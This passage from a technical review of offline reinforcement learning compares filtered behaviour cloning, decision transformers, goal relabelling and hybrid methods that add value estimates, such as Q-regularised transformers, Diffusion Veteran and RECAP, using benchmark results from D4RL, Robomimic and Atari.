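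Filtering matters most when the data mixes good and bad behaviour. On Hopper medium, which comes from a single policy, the fraction kept makes almost no difference. On Hopper medium-replay, the score rises from 27.6 to 70.6 when only the best tenth of the data is kept. Chen and colleagues note that finding the best fraction requires trial runs in the simulator, so they offer percentile cloning to explain their model's behaviour, not as a practical method. But choosing a decision transformer's target return also requires trial runs.

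Filtering greatly hurts performance on Atari. The log has 500,000 steps, so keeping the best tenth leaves 50,000 for learning to play from images. Chen and colleagues conclude that when data is scarce, the decision transformer benefits from training on every trajectory, including those far from the target return. The Pong scores only partly support this. Cloning the best tenth scores 2.5, cloning everything scores 85.2, and the decision transformer scores 106.1. Most of the gap between the filtered clone and the decision transformer therefore comes from discarding data, and the return tokens account for at most 21 points.

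Filtered cloning also works with delayed rewards, because it selects trajectories only by their total reward. In Chen and colleagues' delayed-reward test on Hopper, it averaged 79.7 over the three datasets, against 82.2 for the decision transformer. A method can therefore handle delayed rewards without attention or return tokens.

### A two-layer network in place of the transformer

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) keeps the conditioning but replaces the transformer with a network of two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The network predicts the action from the current state and a desired outcome, with no history. The outcome is either an average future reward or a goal, such as a position in a maze. The paper's version of filtered cloning keeps the top tenth of trajectories, except on AntMaze, where it keeps all the successful ones.

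| Method | Locomotion, nine datasets | AntMaze, six | Kitchen, three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 51.9 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Filtered cloning | 74.0 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision transformer | 74.7 | 19.8 | – |
| RvS with a target return | 71.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| RvS with a goal | – | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| CQL | 80.6 | 50.6 | 48.2 |

In the locomotion column, which leaves out the datasets from random policies, filtering adds 22 points to plain cloning, and the decision transformer adds less than one more. The CQL scores for AntMaze and Kitchen are the published ones. When Emmons and colleagues ran CQL themselves, they got only 11.4 and 18.9, so the comparison with value learning depends heavily on which scores one accepts.

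In one experiment, Emmons and colleagues varied the target return on Walker2d medium-expert, which contains data from two policies, one mediocre and one expert. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. Across the whole range of targets, the network reproduced one policy or the other, never anything in between. The researchers conclude that it imitated a subset of the demonstrations without an explicit filter. Chen and colleagues had found that achieved returns followed the target closely on Walker2d, but they used medium-replay data, which contains many levels of skill.

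A small network needs careful tuning to get these results. It still has to be larger than the networks normally used in online reinforcement learning, probably because it must represent bad behaviour as well as good. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation, helped on the small Kitchen complete dataset but hurt on Hopper medium-expert. Prediction error on held-out data did not reliably identify the best settings. On Kitchen, settings with almost the same error had returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

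Filtering can also beat return conditioning. In the medium and large AntMaze mazes, filtered cloning scored between 28.0 and 42.1, while the decision transformer and return-conditioned RvS both stayed below 8. The log contained successful trajectories worth copying, but conditioning on the return did not isolate them. Filtering hurt on Kitchen complete, where the dataset is small and every demonstration solves the whole task. Keeping only a tenth of the data cut the score from 65.0 to 4.0.

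### Every trajectory as a demonstration of something

RvS did best on AntMaze when it received a goal. The training method behind this result comes from Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. Suppose a robot sets out for room D, wanders through rooms A and B, and ends in C. As an attempt to reach D, the trajectory is a failure, but it is also a successful demonstration of reaching B and C. *Goal relabelling* replaces the intended goal with a state the robot actually reached. Each recorded action then gives many training examples:

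(state sₜ, goal sₜ₊ₕ, steps remaining h) → action aₜ

A 50-step trajectory contains 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later state, so it provides up to 1,225 examples. The learner clones the actions, and the user supplies the real goal at test time. RvS works the same way, except that it picks later states at random and leaves out the number of steps remaining.

Relabelling reduces the need for expert data by changing the task each trajectory is judged on. If the task is to end the episode in state g, any trajectory that does so earns the maximum return. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the behaviour policy tries every action, perfectly cloning the relabelled data gives the policy most likely to reach each goal.

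On AntMaze, conditioning on a goal instead of a return raised RvS's average score from 25.6 to 53.5, and its score on the medium "play" maze from 4.5 to 58.1. A trajectory that never reaches the test goal has a return of zero, so a return-conditioned network cannot learn from it how to succeed. After relabelling, a goal-conditioned network can learn from the same trajectory how to reach every place it passed. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that conditioning on a position helps the network generalise across space, while conditioning on a return does not. They report that RvS beat every method based on dynamic programming that they considered, but they did not include IQL, which had scored 71.2 on the medium "play" maze.

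RvS was also trained on data from a purely random policy, in five tasks that included navigation, opening a door and landing a spacecraft. It reached 62.0 per cent of goals on average, compared with 58.0 per cent for the original method of Ghosh and colleagues, which collects new data as it learns. RvS led only on the door task, where it scored 95.8 and the older method 28.0. The older method did better on the other four. Still, RvS reached most goals after learning only from random actions, which is clear evidence that a cloned policy can work without expert demonstrations when the task is simply to reach a state.

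Relabelling leaves several problems open:

- **Speed.** A trajectory that circles the maze twice before reaching the goal counts as a full success. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, accordingly describe relabelled trajectories as sub-optimal demonstrations, and found that Q-learning on relabelled data outperformed cloning.
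- **Tasks without a goal state.** Running as fast as possible has no final state to relabel, which is why Emmons and colleagues did not test goals on locomotion. According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), the most common form of relabelling assumes a success-or-failure reward and a known rule for which goal each state achieves.
- **Failures.** The learner never treats a missed goal as evidence against the actions that missed it, as *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out.
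- **Improvement.** Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that cloning relabelled data does not necessarily improve the policy. Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with the average behaviour in the log. If the log pools attempts at many goals, that average may be worse than the attempts that were aimed at the goal in question.

A learner given the goal without relabelling still needs good data. Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues, in *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added the intended goal to a decision transformer's input and mixed expert with random data from a simulated robot arm. Success stayed above 80 per cent when only a quarter of the data was expert, but dropped sharply at zero, the only smaller share they tested. The model therefore needed some expert data, though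 less than a quarter might have been enough. They did not test filtered cloning, which could have discarded the random attempts.

### The 2025 comparison on sparse rewards

Omori and colleagues made the most direct test of whether filtering can replace the decision transformer. They followed the set-up of Bhargava and colleagues, who had recommended decision transformers for sparse rewards and low-quality data after comparing them with CQL and unfiltered cloning. Omori and colleagues added cloning on data filtered by a simple rule. On Robomimic's machine-generated data, they kept only the successful trajectories, which made up 16 per cent of the Lift data and 18 per cent of the Can data. On D4RL locomotion, they moved each trajectory's whole return to its last step and kept the top 10 per cent of trajectories. They also trained a decision transformer on the same filtered data.

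| Data | Cloning everything | CQL | Decision transformer | Filtered cloning | Decision transformer, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL medium | 53.91 | 43.94 | 63.11 | 60.76 | 60.21 |
| D4RL medium-replay | 14.60 | 49.04 | 58.75 | 69.35 | 60.51 |
| D4RL medium-expert | 47.72 | 29.36 | 104.31 | 104.55 | 97.99 |
| All nine D4RL datasets | 38.74 | 40.78 | 75.39 | 78.22 | 72.90 |
| Robomimic success rate | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

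Filtered cloning beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets and on both Robomimic tasks. Its network had about half a million parameters, half as many as the transformer, and trained in about a third of the time.

These results are stronger evidence that the two methods perform about equally well than that filtering is better. Most of filtered cloning's lead on D4RL comes from Hopper medium-replay, where it scored 93.53 and the transformer scored 71.59. Without that dataset, the averages are 76.3 and 75.9. Several of its other wins, and the difference on Robomimic, are smaller than the variation between the five training runs. Omori and colleagues also list a target return of 120 for Robomimic, where a success earns 1. Unless they rescaled the rewards, the transformer was given a target far outside its data.

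A tie still counts against the decision transformer, which needs more compute and was supposed to benefit from the trajectories that filtering discards. Omori and colleagues' explanation is similar to the opening argument, and they also ask whether the decision transformer is ever preferable for robotic tasks where the input is a list of measurements. For dense rewards, they rely on earlier studies instead of new experiments, and their tests do not cover learning from images, where Chen and colleagues had found filtering weakest.

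Filtering the transformer's training data lowered its D4RL average from 75.39 to 72.90 (last column of the table), which suggests that it learns something from the poor trajectories and doesn't merely copy the best ones. The clearest loss was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the score fell from 93.66 to 78.24 and varied much more between runs. But the poor trajectories may have helped only by giving a large network enough data to train reliably, since the smaller cloning network scored 92.99 on the same filtered data. Filtering improved the transformer's results on Hopper medium-replay and on Robomimic.

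### When to filter and when to condition

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. If a filter keeps a fraction ρ of N trajectories, the cloned policy learns from only ρN of them. A conditioned policy learns from all N, but has to represent how to act for every return, which is a harder function and may need a larger network. Ignoring what the networks cannot represent, their bounds on the error from limited data are proportional to:

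filtering: C_ρ × H² / (ρN)^(1/4)

conditioning: (C/α) × H² / N^(1/4)

The conditioning bound is the one given earlier, where α is the return coverage. C_ρ is the equivalent of C for the filtered data. If one trajectory in a hundred is good, ρ and α are both 0.01, which multiplies the filtering bound by 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, and the conditioning bound by 100. The bounds favour filtering, but the conditioning bound covers the worst case, in which all the network's errors fall on the rare good trajectories. If skills learned from poor trajectories carry over to good ones, the real error can be far smaller.

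Conditioning should therefore do better when good trajectories are few and the network can still learn something useful from poor ones. Atari fits, because a network can learn to interpret the screen even from losing games. The Adroit pen task also fits, because it has only 25 human demonstrations and the best tenth would be two or three. The decision transformer did better on that task. Filtering should do better when the dataset is large, the good trajectories are numerous enough to cover the task, and the poor ones mostly add behaviour that the network would have to learn and then ignore. The medium-replay results of Omori and colleagues are the best example.

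A filter that uses a single threshold for the whole log may remove every trajectory from a difficult starting state, even the best ones, whereas a conditioned policy can have a different target for each start. A very strict threshold can also favour lucky trajectories over those that result from better choices. Russo illustrates this with 100 options, one of which reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the rest average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good option passes about 92 per cent of the time and a typical mediocre one about 30 per cent. With a threshold of 0.99, the figures are about 1.5 and 6 per cent, so the filter would favour the mediocre options.

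Neither filtered cloning nor the decision transformer performs well when the log contains no good trajectories. Emmons and colleagues measured average scores of 2.6 for filtered cloning, 3.9 for the decision transformer and 10.1 for CQL on the three D4RL locomotion datasets recorded from random policies.

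## The case for adding value estimates to sequence models

Filtered cloning and return conditioning both score an action by the return of the trajectory that contains it, so a good action in a failed attempt gets a poor label. A value function can score each action separately, but its estimates are unreliable for actions that don't appear in the data. Many researchers now combine the two approaches. They train a sequence model to learn which behaviour is plausible given the data, and use a value estimate to choose among the plausible options. Chen and colleagues designed the decision transformer to work without value functions, so this combination partly reverses their aim.

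The combined methods differ in where they use the value estimate and how they learn it. Some use Bellman backups, while others fit the estimate directly to recorded returns. If fitting to returns works well, value estimates are useful but dynamic programming may not be necessary.

### Relabelling the returns

*Q-learning Decision Transformer* leaves the decision transformer unchanged and edits its training data. It first runs CQL on the log to obtain a value V(s) for each state. It then works backwards through each trajectory and replaces every return-to-go with

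Rₜ = rₜ + max(Rₜ₊₁, V(sₜ₊₁))

Suppose the failed attempt in the earlier cube example had an extra first step in which the gripper moves to the cube. Suppose also that CQL assigns a value of 8 to "hovering over the cube" and 9 to "cube held", slightly below the true value of 10.

| Step | Reward | Recorded return-to-go | New return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the cube | 0 | 1 | 0 + max(10, 8) = 10 |
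| Close the gripper | 1 | 1 | 1 + max(0, 9) = 10 |
| Open the gripper | 0 | 0 | 0 + max(0, 0) = 0 |

The first two actions are now examples of how to earn 10, while opening the gripper remains an example of how to earn nothing. The formula takes a maximum because CQL tends to underestimate returns. If even a low estimate exceeds the recorded return, a better continuation probably exists. Otherwise, the formula keeps the recorded return.

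The new labels are no longer consistent as a sequence, since a return-to-go of 10 followed by a reward of 1 should leave 9, not 0. The method therefore recomputes the earlier labels in each training input from the last label. When the model learns to predict the opening of the gripper, its input contains returns-to-go of 1, 1 and 0.

The paper tests this on a six-by-six grid with 100 episodes of random movement, after removing any near-optimal episode. The plain decision transformer earned a total reward of 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the relabelled version 42.2. On this small task, value estimates made up for the absence of expert trajectories. Another test used Hopper medium-replay with the best trajectories removed. The plain decision transformer never outperformed the best remaining trajectory, whereas the relabelled version did once the top 40 to 50 per cent were gone.

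On three Maze2D tasks, relabelling raised the average score from 13.8 to 33.9, compared with 62.0 for CQL. Part of the gap arose because CQL's values were discounted and the recorded returns were not, so the values seldom exceeded the returns and few labels changed. Discounting the returns as well raised the average to 64.5. However, the largest maze needed a discount factor of 0.999 and the others 0.99, so the factor still had to be tuned for each maze.

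### Shortening the history

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) keeps the recorded returns and changes how much history the model receives. Suppose two recorded trajectories pass through the same state, after which one goes well and the other badly. The preceding states identify the trajectory, so a model that receives them tends to continue it, even if it is the bad one. If the model receives only the shared state, both continuations are plausible, and conditioning on a high return can select the better one.

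The model therefore also learns to estimate the highest return-to-go that could follow a history of a given length. Its training loss, like IQL's, penalises underestimates more than overestimates, with a weight of 0.99. At each step, the model compares histories of 1, 3, 5 and more steps, and uses the length with the highest estimate. If the last 15 steps give an estimate of 40 and the last three give 70, it drops the older 12. It also predicts a distribution of returns and shifts it towards high values, so the user does not have to choose a target return.

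These estimates are fitted to recorded returns, without Bellman backups. They can therefore guide the model to the better branch where trajectories cross, but not towards that crossing if the recorded trajectory that led there ended badly. Relabelling with CQL addresses this by passing the value of the better branch back to earlier steps.

On the six medium and medium-replay locomotion datasets, the elastic version averaged 63.4, compared with 66.7 for IQL and 52.5 for the decision transformer. The gain over the decision transformer is probably smaller than these scores suggest, because the decision transformer scores that Chen and colleagues originally reported on the same datasets average 61.7. The ablation is better evidence because it changes only the history length. Over eight datasets, the average was 71.3 with a variable length, 63.5 with a fixed length of 20 and 60.5 with a fixed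 length of 5.

It is less clear that the gain comes from switching between trajectories. Wu and colleagues found that the model chose short histories more often on the medium datasets, where it gained less. They reason that one policy produced all the medium data, so its trajectories share many states but offer few better alternatives. On medium-replay, they think the model benefits mainly by avoiding the influence of poor trajectories.

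### Adding a critic to the training loss

The methods so far use value estimates to change the decision transformer's inputs or training labels. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the estimate into the training objective. Their loss is

L = L_DT − α × average of Q(s, π(s))

where L_DT is the decision transformer's usual squared error, π(s) is the action it outputs and Q is a learned critic. The weight α includes a division by the average size of the Q-values, so that tasks with large rewards do not need a different setting merely because of their scale.

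Suppose the recorded action is 0.2, the critic's estimate rises by 2 for each unit increase in the action, and α is 0.1. The loss (a − 0.2)² − 0.1 × 2a is smallest at a = 0.3. The critic term moves the action towards higher estimated value, and the prediction error keeps it near the recorded action. If the critic's slope is an extrapolation error, it shifts the action by only 0.1. Hu and colleagues prove that the ideal solution never takes an action the behaviour policy would not take. A network trained with squared error has no such guarantee, because it can output 0.3 in this example even if the behaviour policy never would.

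The critic learns by multi-step Bellman backups. For each step in a training window, its target is the sum of the recorded rewards up to the end of the window plus the estimated value at the end. At test time, the user supplies several target returns. The model proposes an action for each, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Hu and colleagues compare their method with its predecessors on dense rewards, delayed rewards and mazes:

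| Data | Decision transformer | CQL | Q-learning decision transformer | Q-regularised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, six medium and medium-replay datasets | 61.7 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 81.0 |
| The same, with the whole reward at the end | 50.8 | 7.2 | 43.0 | 68.6 |
| Maze2D, three mazes | 13.8 | 62.0 | 33.9 | 172.5 |

None of the locomotion datasets in the table comes from an expert policy, yet the Q-regularised transformer scored 102.0 on Hopper medium-replay and 98.5 on Walker2d medium-replay. It scored near 50 on HalfCheetah. The Maze2D comparison is less certain because Lu and colleagues list CQL at only 7.7 on the same three mazes.

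An ablation on Walker2d medium-replay separates the contributions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 32.3 |
| Behaviour cloning with the critic | 82.2 |
| Return-conditioned transformer | 79.4 |
| Transformer, critic only at test time | 87.6 |
| Transformer, critic only in training | 97.7 |
| Transformer, critic in both | 98.5 |

The critic adds 50 points to cloning and 19 to the transformer. With the critic, the transformer still scores 16 points higher than cloning, so on this dataset each part contributes something the other doesn't. Most of the critic's benefit comes from using it during training. Using it only to choose among target returns can't produce an action the transformer wouldn't already have proposed.

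*Q-Transformer* (2023) keeps little of the original decision transformer apart from the network, which it uses as the Q-function. It trains this network with Bellman backups on human demonstrations and data that robots collected autonomously. Its rewards are 0 or 1, so no true value can be negative, but the standard CQL penalty can push estimates below zero. To avoid this, the method pulls the values of unrecorded actions towards zero.

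### Choosing among generated actions and plans

Value estimates can also be used to rank a sequence model's outputs without changing how the model is trained. This is common in diffusion policies, which use denoising to generate the next action instead of a whole plan. IDQL, for example, draws candidate actions from a diffusion model of the behaviour policy and uses values from IQL to choose between them. Lu and colleagues ran it with 256 candidates per decision. Diffusion-QL instead trains the diffusion model on a mixture of cloning and Q-learning losses, much as the Q-regularised transformer does. Both IDQL and Diffusion-QL learn their critics with Bellman backups. On the nine locomotion datasets, Lu and colleagues list scores of 87.9 for Diffusion-QL and 82.1 for IDQL. On Kitchen, they list 61.6 for Diffusion-QL and 66.6 for IDQL.

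Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to whole plans. From their study of more than 6,000 models, they assembled a planner called Diffusion Veteran, which has three separately trained parts:

- A diffusion transformer generates a sequence of future states, without any information about the return.
- An inverse dynamics model, as in Decision Diffuser, supplies the actions.
- A critic takes a sequence of states and predicts the discounted return that followed it in the log.

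To act, the planner generates 50 plans from the current state, keeps the one with the highest predicted return and carries out its first action. It plans in strides, so consecutive states are several time steps apart. A plan of 32 states normally reaches 31 steps ahead, but with a stride of 4 it reaches 124 steps ahead with the same amount of computation.

Diffusion Veteran scored 83.8 on Kitchen, averaged over the partial and mixed datasets. The best earlier planner in the comparison scored 72.5. Lu and colleagues then changed one component at a time, keeping the strides at 4 steps for Kitchen and 15 for Maze2D except where the stride itself was under test:

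| Version | Kitchen | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 163.6 |
| Planning every step | 77.5 | 142.4 |
| Convolutional network instead of a transformer | 24.6 | 155.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance instead of ranking | 83.8 | 93.5 |
| Classifier guidance instead of ranking | 59.9 | 107.4 |
| No guidance or ranking | 52.0 | 37.2 |

Generating actions together with states also lowered the Kitchen score, to 58.3 at a stride of 2, compared with 81.3 for the separate action model. The convolutional network scored 24.6, which probably overstates the transformer's advantage, because Diffuser uses the same kind of network and has a published Kitchen score of 54.1 in the same study. The low score may partly reflect how poorly that network suits the rest of this design.

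Ranking more than quadrupled the score on Maze2D. On Kitchen it only tied with classifier-free guidance, which scored 88.6 at a stride of 2, above the planner's headline score. Lu and colleagues suggest that ranking works best when the dataset contains plenty of near-optimal behaviour. The Maze2D dataset does, but most of the Kitchen data is sub-optimal.

The odds of sampling a good plan support this explanation. If one plan in ten is good, a set of 50 has a 99.5 per cent chance of containing at least one good plan. If only one in a hundred is good, the chance falls to 39 per cent. Guidance can shift the whole distribution towards rarer plans, but ranking can only select from the plans the model generates. Ranking therefore reduces the need for mostly expert data, but the model must still produce good plans fairly often.

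Some methods outperform Diffusion Veteran on certain benchmarks. It averaged 83.5 on locomotion, behind Diffusion-QL. On eight Adroit datasets, it scored 69.5, while IDQL scored 71.0 and a carefully tuned Decision Diffuser scored 71.2.

### A critic without dynamic programming

Diffusion Veteran's critic, like Diffuser's return predictor, learns from recorded returns, so it does not perform dynamic programming. The critic's success weakens the claim that prediction needs no value estimates, but it is not evidence that prediction needs Bellman backups.

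The cube example shows how a planner can work without Bellman backups. If a plan ends at "cube held", a critic fitted to recorded returns values it at 6, the average of the two attempts. If the plan also includes raising the arm, the critic can give it the full 11. The planner generates several continuations and compares them, whereas a Bellman backup takes a maximum over actions. The comparison extends only to the end of the plan, and beyond that the critic's estimate reflects average recorded behaviour. This is one reason longer strides might help.

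The method can still fail where a value backup would succeed. If a high return requires combining two segments that no recorded trajectory joins, the diffusion model has to generate the join, and the critic has to score the combined trajectory correctly without having been trained on one like it.

### Practising after offline training

Another way to reliably estimate an action's value is to let the agent try it. This is no longer offline learning, but it tests whether a decision transformer trained on poor data can recover.

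The usual method, Online Decision Transformer, conditions the model on a high target return, collects new episodes, replaces the target with the return achieved and continues supervised training. This works poorly when the original data is weak. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* suggests that this is because supervised training teaches the model how its action should change with the target return, while improvement depends on how the return changes with the action. The paper adds gradients from TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a Q-function, but keeps the supervised loss dominant.

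Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, removed the supervised loss and adapted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developed for language models. The agent makes several short attempts from the same state. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 10, 6, 4 and 4, the average is 6 and the advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training then makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely.

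For this to work, Luo and Zhu had to stop relabelling the returns. GRPO compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected it. Suppose the model chose an action 20 per cent of the time when given a target return of 3,000, and the episode earned 800. Relabelling changes the target to 800, for which the action's probability might be only 2 per cent. The algorithm then uses a probability ten times too low, which makes training unstable. Earlier researchers had tried relabelling with a related algorithm, PPO, but abandoned PPO because it performed badly.

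The clearest results come from models that started with data from untrained policies. The scores are averages over Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a four-legged walker:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Decision transformer before practice | 12.7 |
| Online Decision Transformer | 20.1 |
| IQL with online practice | 40.8 |
| Online Decision Transformer with TD3 gradients | 82.3 |
| Decision transformer with GRPO | 106.7 |
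| Decision transformer with PPO | 107.7 |

A decision transformer can therefore match the reference expert without any expert trajectories, provided it can continue training online. The comparison doesn't include a transformer trained online from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the random data contributed.

The practice also requires more interaction with the environment. Luo and Zhu report that their methods need several to tens of times more of it than the older methods, though far fewer gradient updates. GRPO also requires returning the simulator to the same state for each attempt in a group, which is rarely possible with a physical machine. For such cases, Luo and Zhu instead train a Q-function to score the candidate actions, which brings back a learned critic.

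### Conditioning on whether an action helped

RECAP, a method used by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, learns from a real robot's attempts without resets or policy gradients. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) apply it in *π\*0.6* to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model also receives a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which during training records whether an action went better than expected. At test time, the label is always positive.

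A separate value network estimates the expected return. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a failed episode ends with a large penalty, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. As in Diffusion Veteran, the network learns from recorded returns without bootstrapping. It predicts the probability that the return falls in each of 201 bins.

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 60 steps. The robot acts for 10 steps, and the network then predicts 45 more. The advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5, meaning the robot is five steps ahead of the first prediction. If it had crumpled the shirt and the new prediction were 80, the advantage would be −10 − 80 + 60 = −30. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task.

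A return-to-go would mix the effect of those 10 steps with everything that happened later. The advantage largely removes the later events, so a good fold can count as positive even if the robot drops the shirt a minute afterwards. The advantage also adjusts for difficulty: a crumpled shirt and a flat one have very different returns, but some actions are better than expected in both situations. The user also does not have to guess an achievable target return.

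Amin and colleagues give practical reasons for conditioning on a label rather than applying a value function in more familiar ways. Policy gradients require the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for models that generate movements by a diffusion-like process. Weighted cloning avoids that problem but gives little weight to poor actions, so, like filtering, it discards much of the data. Conditioning uses every action, and the model learns what to avoid as well as what to copy. It is a form of the guidance that Frans and colleagues analysed, but RECAP usually adjusts the threshold instead of increasing the guidance strength, because strong guidance can push actions to extremes.

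The training data includes tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, further demonstrations of each task, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from human operators who took over during some of those attempts. All corrections receive a positive label. After training on the attempts and corrections, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. It once made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

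These results show that a value estimate can improve a policy beyond the demonstrations it began with, but not that the demonstrations were unnecessary. Skilled people also provided the corrections, which makes it harder to tell how much the robot learned from its own successes and failures.

### Whether the instability returns

One objection is that value estimates bring back the problems sequence modelling was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues still describe most value-based methods as prone to accumulating bootstrapping errors and highly sensitive to their settings.

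The objection holds for some of the hybrids. On Walker2d medium-replay with delayed rewards, relabelling reduced the decision transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6. The researchers traced the drop to CQL, which had overestimated the value of most states despite its penalty. These overestimates became return labels, so the transformer learned to associate ordinary actions with high returns. Increasing the penalty's weight from 5 to 100 raised the score only to 46.9.

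Diffusion policies have similar trouble. Diffusion-QL averaged 44.8 on Adroit with its default learning rate and 62.3 after Lu and colleagues searched for a better one. Online training was unreliable too. The PPO version that did so well from random locomotion data scored 0.2 on one Adroit door dataset, where GRPO scored 96.4. It also lowered a model's score on the smallest AntMaze maze from 50 to zero.

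The Q-regularised transformer is the best counterexample among methods that bootstrap. It outperformed the plain decision transformer on all six delayed-reward datasets and scored 78.5 on the Walker2d dataset where relabelling failed. Hu and colleagues credit the prediction loss, which keeps the policy near recorded actions when the critic is wrong. The long backups probably help too, since switching the critic to one-step backups lowered the score on Walker2d medium-replay with ordinary rewards from 98.5 to 85.6. Longer targets include many recorded rewards before relying on another estimate, instead of just one. However, the method's AntMaze results required careful tuning of the balance between the prediction loss and the Q-value loss.

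The objection is much weaker against Elastic Decision Transformer, Diffusion Veteran and RECAP, which never use their own value estimates as targets when training the critic. The critic can still be wrong, and choosing the highest-scoring of 50 plans favours plans whose value it overestimates. But the error affects one decision and does not spread to the value estimates of earlier states.

An estimate fitted to recorded returns is stable, but it describes how well the behaviour policy usually does, which may be far below what is possible. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is less optimal than a Q-function learned from other policies' data, and say they chose it because it is simple and reliable. RECAP can compensate by collecting new attempts with the improved policy and fitting the values again. With a fixed dataset, the planner has to find better continuations itself,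 or the critic has to learn them through some form of backup.

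## What happens when the data are of mixed quality

In theory, return conditioning should work on a log full of failures if the log also contains some successes, and should fail if it contains none. Bhargava and colleagues recommend the decision transformer for low-quality data, which seems a more favourable conclusion. They trained the decision transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on the same logs and varied one property of the logs at a time, such as the share of good trajectories, the amount of random behaviour or the skill of the human operators. Each score is an average over five training runs.

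The cloning scores in these experiments are unusually low. Cloning averaged 38.7 across the nine locomotion datasets, whereas Ajay and colleagues list 51.9. On Walker2d medium-expert, it scored 38.0, compared with 107.5 in Ajay and colleagues. The small size of the cloning network may be one reason. It had 77,400 parameters, compared with the decision transformer's 730,000, and Emmons and colleagues had found that a network needs extra capacity to represent good and bad behaviour together. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly cloning copes with mixed data.

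### Poor data and late rewards

Bhargava and colleagues first compared ordinary rewards, given at every step, with a version that gives each trajectory's whole return at its last step.

| Locomotion data | Decision transformer, ordinary | CQL, ordinary | Decision transformer, delayed | CQL, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.7 | 67.1 | 62.6 | 43.9 |
| Medium-replay | 65.2 | 78.4 | 64.1 | 49.0 |
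| Medium-expert | 103.6 | 105.4 | 103.2 | 29.4 |
| Average | 77.5 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 40.8 |

Delaying the reward lowered the decision transformer's score by one point and halved CQL's. CQL's lowest score with delayed rewards came on medium-expert, the best of the three kinds of data, so poor data did not cause the drop. With ordinary rewards, CQL led on all three, and its largest lead (13 points) was on medium-replay, which contains the agent's earliest and least skilled attempts. On locomotion, then, the decision transformer had an advantage when rewards were delayed, but not when the data were poor.

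The results differed on Robomimic's machine-generated data, where the decision transformer succeeded in about 88 per cent of trials with a reward only for success and 90 per cent with a reward at every step. Cloning succeeded in 57 per cent and CQL in 30 to 35 per cent. CQL's average includes success rates of 0 and 2 per cent on the Can task, where cloning worked about half the time. Bhargava and colleagues used the settings from existing code unchanged, so CQL may have failed to train on Can.

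In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) ran a similar comparison on Ant, the four-legged walker, and included IQL. Their sparse-reward version gives a reward of 1 to trajectories in the top quarter of returns and 0 to the rest.

| Ant data | Decision transformer, dense | CQL, dense | IQL, dense | Decision transformer, sparse | CQL, sparse | IQL, sparse |
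|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 88.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Medium-replay | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 |
| Medium-expert | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |
| Expert | 122.5 | 122.0 | 125.2 | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 |

CQL's performance did not collapse here, so its trouble with sparse rewards depends on how the experimenter removes the reward. All three methods did about equally well on pure expert data and differed only when the data got worse.

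Oddly, on the medium-expert data, the decision transformer with dense rewards did little better than on the medium data, but with the cruder sparse label it reached expert level. Half of the medium-expert dataset is expert, so the top quarter, which the sparse label marks, should consist almost entirely of expert trajectories. Dense rewards require a numerical target, and a poor choice of target could explain the lower score, though Caunhye and Jeewa did not test this.

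### Keeping only the best or the worst trajectories

In their next experiment, Bhargava and colleagues ranked the locomotion trajectories by return and trained each method on the best X per cent, for a range of X. CQL reached its highest score with about 5 per cent of the data, and the decision transformer with about 20 per cent. On medium-expert, both fractions probably consist entirely of expert trajectories, so the decision transformer needed roughly four times as much expert data as CQL to reach its highest score.

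Adding poorer trajectories affected the three methods differently. On medium-replay, CQL's average fell as the share of the data used grew from 20 to 80 per cent, with marked declines on Hopper and Walker2d. Behaviour cloning did best with the top 20 to 40 per cent and then deteriorated badly. The decision transformer improved or levelled off. Bhargava and colleagues attribute this to the return-to-go, which lets the model tell good trajectories from bad ones.

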